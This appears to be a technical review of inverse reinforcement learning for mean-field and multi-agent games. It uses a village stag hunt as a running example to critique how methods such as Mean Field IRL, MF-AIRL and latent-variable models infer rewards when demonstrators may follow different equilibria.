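City traffic involves too many drivers for anyone to list their joint actions. Mean-field games make such settings manageable by assuming that agents are interchangeable and that each is too small to affect the population. Each agent then needs to know only what share of the others is in each state, a distribution called the mean field, $\mu$. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as an interplay between one representative agent and the population.

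An agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, earns $r(s,a,\mu)$ and moves to a new state with probability $T(s'\mid s,a,\mu)$. If everyone follows the policy $\pi_t$ at step $t$, the distribution at the next step is

$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a sequence of distributions such that the policy is optimal for an agent who takes the distributions as given, and the distributions are the ones that arise when everyone follows the policy. Finding an optimal policy for given distributions is an ordinary single-agent problem, because one agent's deviation doesn't change the distributions. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, note that the equilibrium policy is also an approximate Nash equilibrium when the number of agents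 is large but finite.

### A village of hunters

Suppose each hunter in a large village meets a random partner every day. The mean field is then the share $\mu$ of hunters who choose Stag. Stag has an average payoff of $4\mu$ and Hare has a payoff of 3, so every hunter prefers Stag if $\mu$ is above 3/4 and Hare if it is below. The equilibria are $\mu = 0$, $\mu = 3/4$ and $\mu = 1$, which correspond to the three Nash equilibria of the two-player game.

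If the value of a hare, $h$, is the only unknown, an observer can infer the same about it from each equilibrium as in the two-player game.

An observer who doesn't know how the payoffs depend on $\mu$ learns much less. From a village at $\mu = 1$, the observer can infer only that Stag yields at least as much as Hare when everyone hunts stag. The payoffs at other shares could be anything. The observer might suppose, for instance, that a stag hunter gets 4 however few others take part. If a storm kept 40% of the hunters away from the stag, the observer would expect the rest to keep hunting stag. In fact Stag would yield only 2.4, and they would do better hunting hares.

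A population that is still changing reveals more than one that has settled down, because each step shows how agents choose at a different distribution rather than at the same one.

### One planner for the whole population

Yang and colleagues introduced the first inverse method for mean-field games in 2018. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method turns the game into a single Markov decision process. The state is the distribution $\mu_t$, the action is the policy that everyone follows at that step, and the reward is the population's average reward. The equation above determines the next state. Yang and colleagues could then use single-agent IRL to infer the average reward.

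Chen and colleagues object that an optimal policy for this process maximizes the average reward and so is a social optimum. Individual agents in an equilibrium have no reason to reach a social optimum. The method therefore makes the same assumption about a population that team methods make about a few agents, and has similar errors.

In the village, the average reward is $4\mu^2 + h(1-\mu)$. This curves upwards as a function of $\mu$, so its maximum is always at $\mu = 0$ or $\mu = 1$.

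| Observed share hunting stag | Mean-field equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h \le 4$ | $h \le 4$ |
| 3/4 | $h = 3$ | No value fits |
| 0 | $h \ge 0$ | $h \ge 4$ (false) |

For a village at 3/4, the planner's best fit is $h = 4$, and even then the average hunter earns 0.75 less than the optimum.

The planner's view can be wrong even when a game has only one mean-field equilibrium, although Chen and colleagues claim that such an equilibrium is also the social optimum. Suppose that a hunter who takes hares gets 5, instead of 3, when the partner hunts stag. Hunting hare then earns $3 + 2\mu$ on average, which is more than the $4\mu$ from hunting stag at every $\mu$. The only equilibrium is $\mu = 0$, where everyone earns 3, but everyone would earn 4 at $\mu = 1$.

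### Inferring one agent's reward

Chen and colleagues propose a method they call Mean Field IRL, which infers the reward of an individual agent. They estimate the demonstrated distributions $\mu^E$ by counting how often the recorded agents are in each state at each step. They hold these distributions fixed and look for a reward that maximizes

$$J(\mu^E,\pi^E) - \max_\pi J(\mu^E,\pi),$$

where $J$ is an agent's expected return and $\pi^E$ is the demonstrated policy. The difference is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrated policy is a best response to the demonstrated distributions. This is conditional inversion, with the population in place of the other players. It works whichever equilibrium the population is in, and nobody has to solve the game.

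Their theorem is that, with unlimited data, the true reward parameters are among those that make the difference zero. They present this as showing the method is a consistent estimator, but other parameters can also make it zero. A reward of zero does so for any behaviour, and in a village where everyone hunts stag, so does every $h$ up to 4.

The practical algorithm picks one value from this range only because it uses a computational shortcut. An exact best response jumps when the reward changes, which makes gradients useless, so the algorithm replaces it with a noisy response that follows the logit formula with a precision of 1. The noisy response earns slightly less than the best response, so the difference can now be positive. In a one-day version of the village, the difference is largest at $h \approx 2.7$ if everyone hunts stag and at $h \approx 1.3$ if everyone takes hares, so the algorithm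 returns these estimates regardless of what hares are really worth.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with the population-level method on five simulated populations of 100 agents, over 50 steps. In three, which modelled investment in product quality, the spread of malware and a form of rock-paper-scissors, the demonstrators followed an equilibrium. The researchers computed this equilibrium by alternating between best responses and the distributions those responses produce, so the solver's starting point could affect which equilibrium the demonstrators followed. In the other two, a virus model and a choice between left and right, the demonstrators followed a social optimum.

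The individual-level method came close to the experts in all five. The population-level method came close only in the two with a social optimum, and it needed more data there. One recorded game provides 100 trajectories for the individual-level method but only one example for the population-level method.

These comparisons are weak evidence about whether the inferred rewards would predict an equilibrium. The researchers compared the social optimum under the inferred reward with the true one, because a social optimum is more likely than an equilibrium to be unique. In the village, everyone hunting stag is the social optimum for every $h$ below 4. An inferred $h = 1$ would therefore get a perfect score, even though hunters would then go after the stag whenever more than a quarter of the others did, and the true threshold is three quarters.

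### Populations that make mistakes

Mean Field IRL assumes that agents always take an optimal action. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows for mistakes by adding an entropy term to each agent's reward. In the resulting entropy-regularized equilibrium, each agent's policy maximizes reward plus entropy given the distributions, and the distributions again follow from the policy.

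In the village, the share $\mu$ must satisfy the same equation as the probability of Stag in the two-hunter QRE, so the village also has one equilibrium when the precision $\lambda$ is below about 3.59 and three when it is above.

MF-AIRL extends adversarial IRL, a single-agent method, to large populations. As in MA-AIRL, a discriminator and a sampler train against each other. A maximum-likelihood method would normally need the distributions that each candidate reward produces. These have no formula, so MF-AIRL uses distributions estimated from the demonstrations instead. The theory assumes that the demonstrators' equilibrium is unique, but with the estimated distributions the algorithm never has to find it. As with two noisy hunters, an observer with enough data can infer the correct $h$ at any of the village's equilibria.

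The team tested MF-AIRL on the same five models, with demonstrators who followed an entropy-regularized equilibrium. They inferred rewards from 100 trajectories, changed the models' transition rules, and then measured how far the predicted policy was from the true one. The table gives this difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all states and steps, so lower values are better.

| Model | Population-level method | Mean Field IRL | MF-AIRL |
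|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Malware | 1.54 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Virus | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.47 | 6.56 | 6.11 |
| Left or right | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

MF-AIRL did best on all five models, but it was the only method whose assumptions matched the demonstrators' behavior and the only one with a shaping term to separate rewards from future value. When the demonstrators followed an exact equilibrium, Mean Field IRL was slightly more accurate than MF-AIRL on all five models. With a temperature of 0.1, MF-AIRL was again more accurate on all five.

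Predicting the new policies was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers computed the new equilibrium with the true reward. They used the inferred reward only to work out how an agent would respond to that population. In the village, the observer would be told what share of hunters will go after the stag. The test therefore doesn't show which equilibrium a population would reach under the inferred reward.

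### When a population has only one equilibrium

Monotonicity is one condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium. It is often named after Lasry and Lions, two of the mathematicians who founded the field. In a one-shot game, let $\mu_x$ be the share of agents who choose action $x$ and $u_x(\mu)$ the payoff of that action. The game is strictly monotone if, for any two different distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

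$$\sum_x (\mu_x-\mu'_x)\,\big[u_x(\mu)-u_x(\mu')\big] < 0.$$

Under this condition, actions tend to lose value as more agents choose them. This rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose that $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are different equilibria. Under the payoffs that $\mu$ produces, agents who choose according to $\mu$ earn at least as much as agents who choose according to $\mu'$. Under the payoffs that $\mu'$ produces, the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum in the condition is at least zero, which contradicts the condition. The argument extends to games over time if the population affects agents' rewards but not their transitions.

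Congestion games are typical examples, since a road becomes less attractive as more drivers use it. Coordination games are the typical case where the condition fails. For the hunters, the sum is $4(\mu-\mu')^2$, which is positive because Stag becomes more valuable as more hunters choose it.

The other condition relies on noise. If everyone expects a share $\mu$ to hunt stag and replies with the logit formula, the share who choose Stag changes by at most $\lambda$ times any change in $\mu$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, two different expectations therefore always lead to replies that are closer together than the expectations were. Such a map, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point, and repeated replies converge to it from any start. The same threshold guaranteed a unique QRE for two hunters.

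In the adversarial paper, Chen and colleagues credit Cui and Koeppl (2021) with the general result that the equilibrium is unique if the entropy term is large enough compared with the rewards. They then set the entropy term's weight to 1, reasoning that rescaling the rewards can adjust the balance. Rescaling doesn't harm inference, but a weight of 1 doesn't by itself guarantee a unique equilibrium. At this weight, the village has one equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 3, but three with payoffs of 40 and 30.

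### Copying a population whose behaviour changes its surroundings

Someone who only wants to reproduce a population's behaviour could copy its policy without inferring a reward. Ramponi and colleagues (2023) study this kind of imitation in mean-field games, including games where the transitions depend on the population.

This dependence can make small copying errors much more serious. Suppose that in every state the copied action probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\varepsilon$. If the population doesn't affect the transitions, the distribution after $t$ steps is off by at most $t\varepsilon$. If an error of $d$ in the distribution can also change the transition probabilities by up to $Ld$, the bound becomes

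$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(1+L)^t-1}{L}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 0.1$, the bound after 50 steps rises from 0.05 to about 1.16, on a scale where 2 means the two distributions do not overlap. For example, if everyone who copies a city's drivers uses the main road slightly too often, the extra traffic puts them in situations the original drivers rarely faced. The bound describes the worst case, and congestion could keep the error small by pushing drivers back to other roads.

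Mean Field IRL and MF-AIRL hold the population fixed at its observed distribution during inference, which removes the feedback between agents' policies and that distribution. The feedback returns when everyone acts on the inferred reward.

### Settled populations

Two recent methods deal with populations whose distribution no longer changes. Both assume the observer knows this distribution, $\mu^E$, and the long-run averages of certain features of the demonstrators' behaviour. They choose the policy with the greatest entropy among all those that keep the distribution at $\mu^E$ and match those averages.

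If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, this policy earns the same reward as the demonstrators' policy. So if the demonstrators' policy was optimal given $\mu^E$, the chosen policy is too, and together with $\mu^E$ it forms an equilibrium of the true game. Anahtarci and colleagues state that the demonstrations can come from any equilibrium and that the game may have more than one. But the result concerns only the policy and does not show that the inferred reward is the true one.

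Anahtarci and colleagues discount future rewards and describe the unknown reward with a kernel, a measure of how similar two situations are. With a kernel, the reward can depend on many features, even infinitely many, that don't have to be listed. They prove that their gradient method approaches a point where the gradient is zero and that any such point solves the entropy problem. They leave the effect of limited data to future work.

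The researchers tested the method on drivers who choose between a main road and an alternative at four levels of congestion. The drivers take the main road 85% of the time in light traffic but only 20% in heavy traffic. The error in the recovered policy was 0.10% with the kernel and 11.60% with a simpler reward that adds separate terms for congestion, road and population. The simpler reward could not reproduce the drivers' change in preference because it ranks the two roads the same way at every level of congestion. The researchers acknowledge that it could have fit perfectly with terms that combine congestion and road, which they left out.

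The example shows little about inferring rewards from an equilibrium, because the researchers specified the drivers' policy directly rather than deriving it from a reward. The policy and the distribution are also inconsistent. The distribution has 5% of drivers in heavy traffic, but under the stated policy and transition rules this share would rise to about 7.9% after one step.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) drop discounting and measure success by the average reward per step. Discounting normally guarantees that the equations for an agent's best noisy policy have a unique solution. To replace this guarantee in the kernel version, they assume that each step has some fixed chance of leading to certain states, whatever the agent does. They also prove that, for a reward with a fixed list of features,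 gradient descent converges at a geometric rate under a condition on how the features and transitions vary.

In the first example, computers suffer from malware at ten levels of severity, from 0 to 0.9, and owners can pay to repair them. In the equilibrium used as the expert, owners repair at 0.5 and above. The recovered policy repairs with probability 0.86 at 0.5 and at least 0.98 at higher levels. It can approach the expert's behaviour but never match it exactly, because the method's policies always randomize and these experts never do. The game poses little difficulty for equilibrium selection because every equilibrium has the same average severity. This follows from the monotonicity argument, since malware costs an owner more when the average severity is higher and the population does not affect the transitions.

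Their second example is closer to the stag hunt. Customers choose between two service providers, and each provider becomes more attractive as its share of customers grows. Switching providers costs 0.3, and using the less preferred one costs 0.1 per period. In the expert equilibrium, the providers' shares are 70% and 30%. The method recovered these shares almost exactly, and its largest error in any action probability was 0.065.

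The same reward also supports an equilibrium with shares of 90% and 10%. At 70% and 30%, a customer who uses and prefers the smaller provider would gain only about 0.015 per period by switching to the larger one. Random changes move customers between providers, so the gain lasts five periods on average and does not cover the cost of switching. At 90% and 10%, the gain is about 0.13 per period, or 0.65 in total, so these customers switch too and keep the larger provider's share at 90%.

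The inferred reward is unlikely to predict this second equilibrium. Its kernel compares every situation with reference points that all have shares of 70% and 30%. At 90% and 10%, the kernel part of the reward is 5% smaller for every state and action, so customers of the smaller provider have little new reason to leave.

Estimating the distribution also requires that all the recordings come from one population. If an observer pooled equal numbers of recordings from a village at $\mu = 1$ and one at $\mu = 0$, the hunters would seem indifferent at a share of 1/2, which implies $h = 2$. Later work adds a context variable to each recording to distinguish such populations.

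## Latent variables and mixtures for demonstrators who follow different equilibria

Pooling recordings from different equilibria causes the same trouble with pairs of hunters as it does with whole villages. Suppose that every hunter has $h = 3$ and $\lambda = 5$. Half the pairs are in the QRE near both-Stag, where each hunter goes after the stag on 99.2% of days. The other half are in the QRE near both-Hare, where hardly anyone ever does. An observer who pools the records finds that hunters choose Stag 49.6% of the time, and the QRE formula then gives

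$$h = 4 \times 0.496 - \tfrac15 \ln\frac{0.496}{0.504} \approx 1.99.$$

This estimate fits a hunter who is nearly indifferent between Stag and Hare, but the data contain no such hunter.

The estimate depends on the share of pairs that follow each convention. It would be 0.84 if 10% of the pairs were near both-Stag, 2.76 if 75% were, and 3.15 if 90% were. More data from the same mixture make the estimate more precise but do not move it towards 3.

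The joint records are evidence against the pooled model, which predicts that partners choose differently on half of all days, when they actually do so on fewer than 1%. An observer who knows which records belong to which pair can easily sort the pairs by equilibrium, because a single day on which both partners choose Hare is about 16,000 times as likely from a pair near both-Hare as from a pair near both-Stag.

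With unlimited data, the formula gives $h = 3$ for each group separately, but with limited data the pairs near both-Hare again reveal little about $h$. If the observer records 1,000 choices by these hunters and none is Stag, the observer can be 95% confident that the probability of Stag is below 0.3%, which implies only that $h$ is at least 1.17. A million choices with no Stag would raise this lower bound only to 2.54. The precise estimate has to come from the pairs near both-Stag, and it applies to the other pairs only if both groups value hares equally.

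### Three places for a hidden variable

A latent-variable model gives each recording $\tau$ a hidden label $z$ and treats the data as a mixture:

$$p(\tau) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(\tau\mid z).$$

The observer estimates how common each label is and how agents with that label behave. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label for a particular recording. How to interpret the model depends on what can vary with the label.

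| Where the variable sits | What differs between recordings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | What the agents want | Some hunters like hares more than others do |
| Policy or equilibrium | How agents with the same rewards coordinate | Some pairs have settled on Stag and others on Hare |
| Roles | Which agent follows which policy | At a junction, sometimes one driver yields and sometimes the other |

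A latent variable in the reward and one in the equilibrium can each fit the same data perfectly. Suppose the observer knows that $\lambda = 5$ but none of the payoffs. One explanation is that all hunters have the true payoffs, which make the better action depend on the partner, and the two groups differ only in their conventions.

The other explanation is that the groups have different tastes. Whatever their partners do, hunters in the first group prefer Stag by 0.97 and hunters in the second prefer Hare by 3. A hunter in the first group would then choose Stag with probability $\sigma(5 \times 0.97)$, or 99.2%, and one in the second with probability $\sigma(-15)$, or about one in 3.3 million. These are the frequencies in the data, so observing the same pairs for more days could not favour either explanation.

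### Telling tastes from conventions

The observer can rule out different tastes by assuming that everyone has the same rewards. In a QRE with common payoffs, Stag's average advantage is a linear function of how often the partner plays Stag. Two groups determine this line, so testing the fit requires a third. For example, a pair in the middle equilibrium, where both play Stag 83% of the time, should show an average advantage of $4 \times 0.83 - 3 = 0.32$. Two hunters whose partners play Stag equally often should also choose Stag equally often. If they do not, their payoffs or their precision must differ.

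Without that assumption, the observer needs hunters to face new circumstances. The table compares what the two explanations predict.

| New circumstance | Different tastes | Different conventions |
|---|---|---|
| A hunter from a stag pair joins a partner known to take hares every day | Stag on 99% of days | Stag almost never |
| Anyone who goes after the stag gets an extra 2; pairs that used to take hares | Stag on 0.7% of days | Stag on 0.8% of days |
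| The extra payment is 2.3 instead | Stag on 3% of days | Stag almost every day |

The prediction for a new partner applies only after the hunter has learned the partner's habits. On the first morning, a hunter who expects the partner to be at the stag will go there under either explanation. A change in payoffs separates the explanations only if it is large enough. An extra 2 leaves the equilibrium near both-Hare in place, so hunters with that convention keep taking hares. With an extra 2.3, that equilibrium disappears and only the one near both-Stag remains.

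### A hidden variable for each agent's reward

Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, make both the reward and the policy depend on the latent variable. They wanted to model traffic with a large and varying number of agents without learning a separate reward for each. All agents share one reward function $r_\phi(a_i,s\mid z_i)$, and each has its own continuous latent variable $z_i$, drawn from a normal distribution.

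Averaging the likelihood over every possible $z_i$ is difficult, so the researchers train a network $q_\omega(z_i\mid\tau_i)$ to infer the variable from the agent's own trajectory. They then maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For each agent, the bound is the average, over values of $z_i$ drawn from $q_\omega$, of

$$\sum_t r_\phi(a_i^t,s^t\mid z_i) - \log Z(r_\phi,z_i) - \log q_\omega(z_i\mid\tau_i) + \log p(z_i),$$

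where $Z$ makes the trajectory probabilities sum to one. The first two terms measure how well the reward explains the trajectory, and the last two keep the inferred values close to the normal distribution. Gruver and colleagues optimize the first two with adversarial training, assuming an LSBRE as Yu and colleagues do. An extra term makes the policy reproduce a demonstrated trajectory from its inferred $z_i$, which keeps the variable informative.

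This reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so in the one-shot hunting game it could explain the hunters' choices only by their tastes. The restriction matters less in traffic if the state includes the positions of other vehicles. The model also draws each agent's variable independently, even though the two members of a pair share a convention. If it learned from the mixed hunters and then generated new pairs, half of those pairs would combine a stag hunter with a hare hunter.

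The researchers tested the method on recordings of motorway traffic and of aircraft near airports. The table gives the distance in metres between generated and real trajectories.

| Data | Average, without variable | Average, with variable | At the end, without variable | At the end, with variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5.03 | 4.93 | 5.68 | 5.61 |
| Aircraft | 670 | 596 | 808 | 785 |

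The latent variable improved results by 11% on average for aircraft and by 2% for cars. Nobody knows the true rewards of these pilots and drivers, and the researchers did not check what the variable had captured. It could be a preference, a level of skill or a local convention about who goes first.

### A context for each population

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, extend MF-AIRL to recordings from several populations. Each recording has a hidden context $m$, which takes one of a fixed number of values. The reward, the policy and the mean field can depend on $m$, but the transition rule and the initial distribution are the same for every context.

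If the researchers simply added $m$ as an input, training could ignore it and return one reward for everyone. They therefore also require that the context be recognizable from the behaviour that the learned reward produces. With reward parameters $\omega$ and an inference network $q_\psi(m\mid\tau)$, the objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_m\Big[D\big(p_E(\tau\mid m)\,\Vert\,p_\omega(\tau\mid m)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau\sim p_\omega(\cdot\mid m)}\big[\log q_\psi(m\mid\tau)\big].$$

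The first term brings the model's trajectories close to the demonstrators' in each context. The second favours contexts that the network can identify. As in MF-AIRL, the researchers replace the unknown mean field with an estimate from the data, this time weighting each recording by the probability that it belongs to context $m$. (Their printed formula omits a division by the context's overall frequency. For two equally common villages, one hunting stag and the other hare, it would put the share of stag hunters in the first at 1/2 instead of 1.)

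The method could in principle explain those two villages with a single reward, because their mean fields already differ. But the objective doesn't favor a single reward over different rewards, since the villages are easy to recognize either way.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could separate demonstrators by goal. In the virus, malware and investment models from the earlier mean-field studies, they gave each context its own reward function, computed an equilibrium for each and mixed the recordings evenly. The policies computed from the inferred rewards were close to the demonstrators', while MF-AIRL and the population-level method, which pool all the recordings, did much worse. The paper shows these results only in charts. Because the rewards differed between contexts, the test cannot show whether the method would wrongly infer different rewards for populations that differ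 only in their equilibrium.

They also applied the method to taxi records from part of Queens, New York, divided into a ten-by-ten grid, with two contexts meant to capture drivers' preferences. Depending on the upper limit on prices, the new policy raised average profit by 2.3 to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents a ride, and served 0.4 to 0.7% fewer passengers. The researchers calculated these profits with a neural network that depends on the inferred context, rather than measuring drivers' actual earnings. The model also treats each context as a separate population with its own mean field. This assumption fits two isolated villages better than it fits taxi drivers who have different preferences but compete for the same passengers.

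### Roles within a team

At a junction, one driver always yields and the other goes straight, but the recordings list the two in random order, so each listed driver goes straight half the time. The demonstrators never crash, but two simulated drivers that each followed this average independently would crash in a quarter of their encounters, because the average omits which driver has which role.

Le, Yue and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, infer such roles while they train one policy $\pi_k$ for each role. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the assignment of recorded agents to roles, $\mathcal{D}$ the data and $\ell$ the imitation error. They minimize

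$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_k(s_k))\mid \mathcal{A},\mathcal{D}\big] - \beta\,H(\mathcal{A}\mid\mathcal{D}),$$

where the entropy term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes assignments with low entropy. The algorithm alternates between two tasks. It assigns each trajectory to the role it fits best, with one agent per role, and trains the policies on that assignment. It then runs the policies together and updates its statistical model of the roles from the trajectories they produce. Training the policies together matters because each must cope with the others' mistakes.

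The researchers tested the method on a game in which four predators must surround one prey. Each demonstrator always approached from one particular side, but the learner was not given these assignments.

| Predators | Failed to catch the prey | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 2% | 18.3 |
| Policies trained with inferred roles | 8% | 22 |
| Policies trained with arbitrary roles | 70% | 42 |

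The policies trained with arbitrary roles also had an advantage in this test because their prey had to move after the predators had decided, which made it easier to catch. Without that advantage, these policies failed almost every time. The paper reports that the policies trained with inferred roles would have caught the prey every time if they had had the same advantage. The learner could also obtain the demonstrators' correct action in any situation it reached during training, which is rarely possible when the demonstrators are people.

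Le and colleagues modeled the movements of ten defenders using data from 45 professional soccer matches. Players can swap roles during a play, and inferring those roles substantially reduced the distance between predicted and actual positions. Separate policies for each role did about as well as a central policy given every player's state.

The method copies behaviour and infers no reward, but roles in the predator game create the same ambiguity as the two groups of hunters. The researchers trained each demonstrator with a reward for reaching its own side of the prey, so the demonstrators wanted different things. Four predators who wanted only to catch the prey, and had agreed who would go where, could have produced the same behaviour. All the demonstrations used the same assignment of sides, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover hidden roles within one convention, not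 whether it could separate several conventions.

### Which driver goes first

*Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers* uses separate variables for drivers' preferences and the equilibrium they follow. One neural network infers preferences, such as desired speed, from how the drivers have been driving. A second network identifies likely merging orders and times, and a solver computes a local equilibrium for each. The second network also assigns each equilibrium a probability, so the model can predict that two drivers with known preferences might merge in either order.

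The equilibrium is hidden only when the model makes a prediction. During training, each recording shows who went first and when, so the researchers can train the equilibrium network directly on the correct answers. This is much easier than discovering the groups, and it works because a merging order, unlike a preference, is visible.

The researchers tested two versions of the model on motorway merges, predicting the next seven seconds. The second version builds in more knowledge about how speeds change. The average errors, in metres, were as follows.

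| Data | Basic version | Second version | Two purely data-driven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, 25 merges | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 and 5.2 |
| Second dataset, 23 merges | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 and 3.7 |

The paper warns that the datasets are small. The scores use only the most probable equilibrium, so they give little evidence about whether the probabilities of the others are right. They also don't show that the model divides the explanation correctly between preferences and equilibrium, because both networks take the same past movements as input. For example, a driver who approaches fast may want to drive fast, expect the other driver to yield, or both.

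Separating the two still makes the model useful for decisions. In a simulated emergency, a self-driving car had to brake beside a car that was joining the motorway. The model found one equilibrium in which the self-driving car stopped and the other car merged ahead of it, and another in which the self-driving car kept rolling slowly and the other merged behind. The paper notes that knowing the game is not enough to determine which equilibrium the car should choose, although the equilibrium probabilities may help. Peters and colleagues' robot addresses that choice by updating its beliefs about the equilibrium as people move.

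### Six ways to swap places

Some newer methods reproduce several conventions without labelling them. *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and repeatedly remove noise until a plausible plan remains. Different starting noise can lead to different conventions, so the noise serves as the hidden variable within the policy. The method trains the agents' policies together. Afterwards, each agent plans on its own using what it can observe, carries out the first few steps and plans again.

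In the main test, two agents swap places around a central obstacle. The demonstrations were split evenly among six ways of doing this. In two, the agents pass on opposite sides of the obstacle, and in the other four they take the same side and one yields. The demonstrations differed in how the agents coordinated but not in the agents' goals. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 with each kind of collision.

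| Method | With the other agent | With the obstacle | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 18 | 98 | 98 |
| MA-GAIL | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Diffusion without observing the other agent | 52 | 1 | 52 |
| MIMIC-D | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Direct copying averaged the different routes and went through the obstacle. Song and colleagues' adversarial method always produced the same path from a given start. A diffusion model that did not observe the other agent produced plausible individual routes but often combined incompatible ones, much as modeling hunters separately would pair a stag hunter with a hare hunter.

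MIMIC-D can correct a mismatch because each agent observes what the other is doing and replans. In a test with two real robot arms carrying a basket past an obstacle, the arms sometimes started in opposite directions and then moved to the same side. They succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after training on only eight demonstrations for each side. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that agents in highly symmetric settings may still choose incompatible plans and collide or get stuck.

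Dong and colleagues contrast their approach with MisoDICE, another method from 2025, which learns from unlabelled demonstrations whose quality varies with the demonstrators' skill. They say its policies are nearly deterministic, which limits its ability to reproduce several conventions.

MIMIC-D does not infer rewards, but its swapping task would be a good test for methods that do. The agents had the same goals in all six kinds of demonstration, so a method with a hidden variable in the reward should infer the same preferences for each kind. Any difference in the inferred preferences would be an error caused by attributing a difference in convention to the reward.

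## What an inferred reward is worth when the assumed equilibrium is wrong

A method that treats a convention as a preference infers the wrong reward, although a wrong reward can still be good enough for some purposes. Researchers have seldom measured directly how much harm this error does. The closest evidence comes from simulated soccer matches and from an auction in which one bidder faces new opponents.

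### Soccer matches between inferred rewards

The soccer matches come from *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*. Two players followed minimax strategies in a zero-sum game much like the soccer game described earlier. Lin, Adams and Beling then used four methods to infer rewards from the players' complete policies. One method assumed an adversarial equilibrium, one a zero-sum game, and one only a Nash equilibrium. The fourth treated the opponent as part of the environment.

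Each of the four sets of inferred rewards went to a new agent, and the true rewards went to a fifth. Every agent computed a minimax strategy for a game in which the ball changed hands with a different probability than in the demonstrations. The agent with the adversarial-equilibrium rewards then played 5,000 games against each of the others under every prior and every ball-exchange probability. The table gives the percentage of games it won and lost when the ball changed hands with probability 0.4 and the prior encoded some structure of the game. The remaining games were draws.

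| Prior mean | Against true rewards | Against zero-sum rewards | Against Nash rewards | Against single-agent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards having the ball | 20.4–25.5 | 22.8–28.9 | 27.1–0 | 25.1–0 |
| Guesses that the goals are somewhere at the ends | 24.9–24.9 | 24.9–25.1 | 25.3–0 | 28.5–10.1 |
| Knows the goal squares | 25.3–24.8 | 25.3–25.1 | 24.9–0 | 25.8–0 |

Only the matches against the zero-sum agent isolate the effect of the solution concept, because both agents' rewards came from the same prior and the same kind of optimization. The two agents were equally strong with a good prior mean, but the zero-sum agent won more often with the worst one. The game was in fact zero-sum, and assuming this apparently made up for some of the knowledge missing from the prior.

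The Nash agent won no games under any prior or exchange probability, but this is weak evidence against assuming a Nash equilibrium. Its method also used a different optimization and no prior knowledge of soccer, and the lack of prior knowledge alone could explain the defeats. When Lin, Adams and Beling combined the poorest prior mean with the assumption that all rewards were independent, the adversarial-equilibrium agent never won a game either. The single-agent method was limited in another way, because its rewards could not depend on what the opponent did.

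The demonstrators' minimax equilibrium was also an adversarial equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium, so each method learned from players who satisfied its solution concept. The matches therefore measure how much a stronger correct assumption helps, but they don't test the effect of a false one.

The grid-world experiments in the same paper come closer to testing a wrong equilibrium assumption. Lin, Adams and Beling ran their cooperative method, the Nash-based method and the single-agent method on demonstrations of cooperative play. For each inferred reward, they then paired an agent that used it with a partner that kept to the demonstrated policy. The shortfall in the table is the mean squared difference between the pair's total value and the true maximum.

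| Method | Reward error, first grid | Shortfall, first grid | Reward error, second grid | Shortfall, second grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.0015 | 0.099 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Single-agent | 0.061 | 0.223 | 0.060 | 0.179 |
| Nash | 0.104 | 0.197 | 0.106 | 0.202 |

The method with the matching assumption did best, but the methods again differed in their optimization and prior too. Cooperative play can also be a Nash equilibrium, and if it was here, the Nash assumption was true but weaker than the cooperative one. The table does show that reward error predicts performance poorly. In the first grid, the Nash-based reward was further from the true reward than the single-agent reward was, yet the agent that used the Nash-based reward did slightly better.

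### The auction with new opponents

In Fu and colleagues' auction test, described earlier, one bidder faced opponents with lower valuations than in training. The bidder's valuation averaged 1, and its three opponents' valuations had averaged 1.33, 1.66 and 2 in training. The table compares the bidder's average payoffs in the two auctions.

| Bidder's strategy | Training auction | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
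| Equilibrium with the true utility | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Equilibrium with the inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Equilibrium with the neural utility | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Old bidding strategy repeated | 0.208 | 0.386 |

In the training auction, the neural utility earned 87% of what the true utility earned, and someone who looked only at that auction might have accepted it. Against the new opponents it earned 79%, while the inferred valuation earned 99%. The valuation did better because its designers had already specified that a winner's utility is the valuation minus the price, so the data only had to determine one number.

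The comparison between the neural utility and the repeated strategy is less reliable. The repeated strategy's results varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.117) that the gap of 0.02 could easily be chance. Its result in training is also odd, because an exact copy of the equilibrium strategy should have earned 0.257 there.

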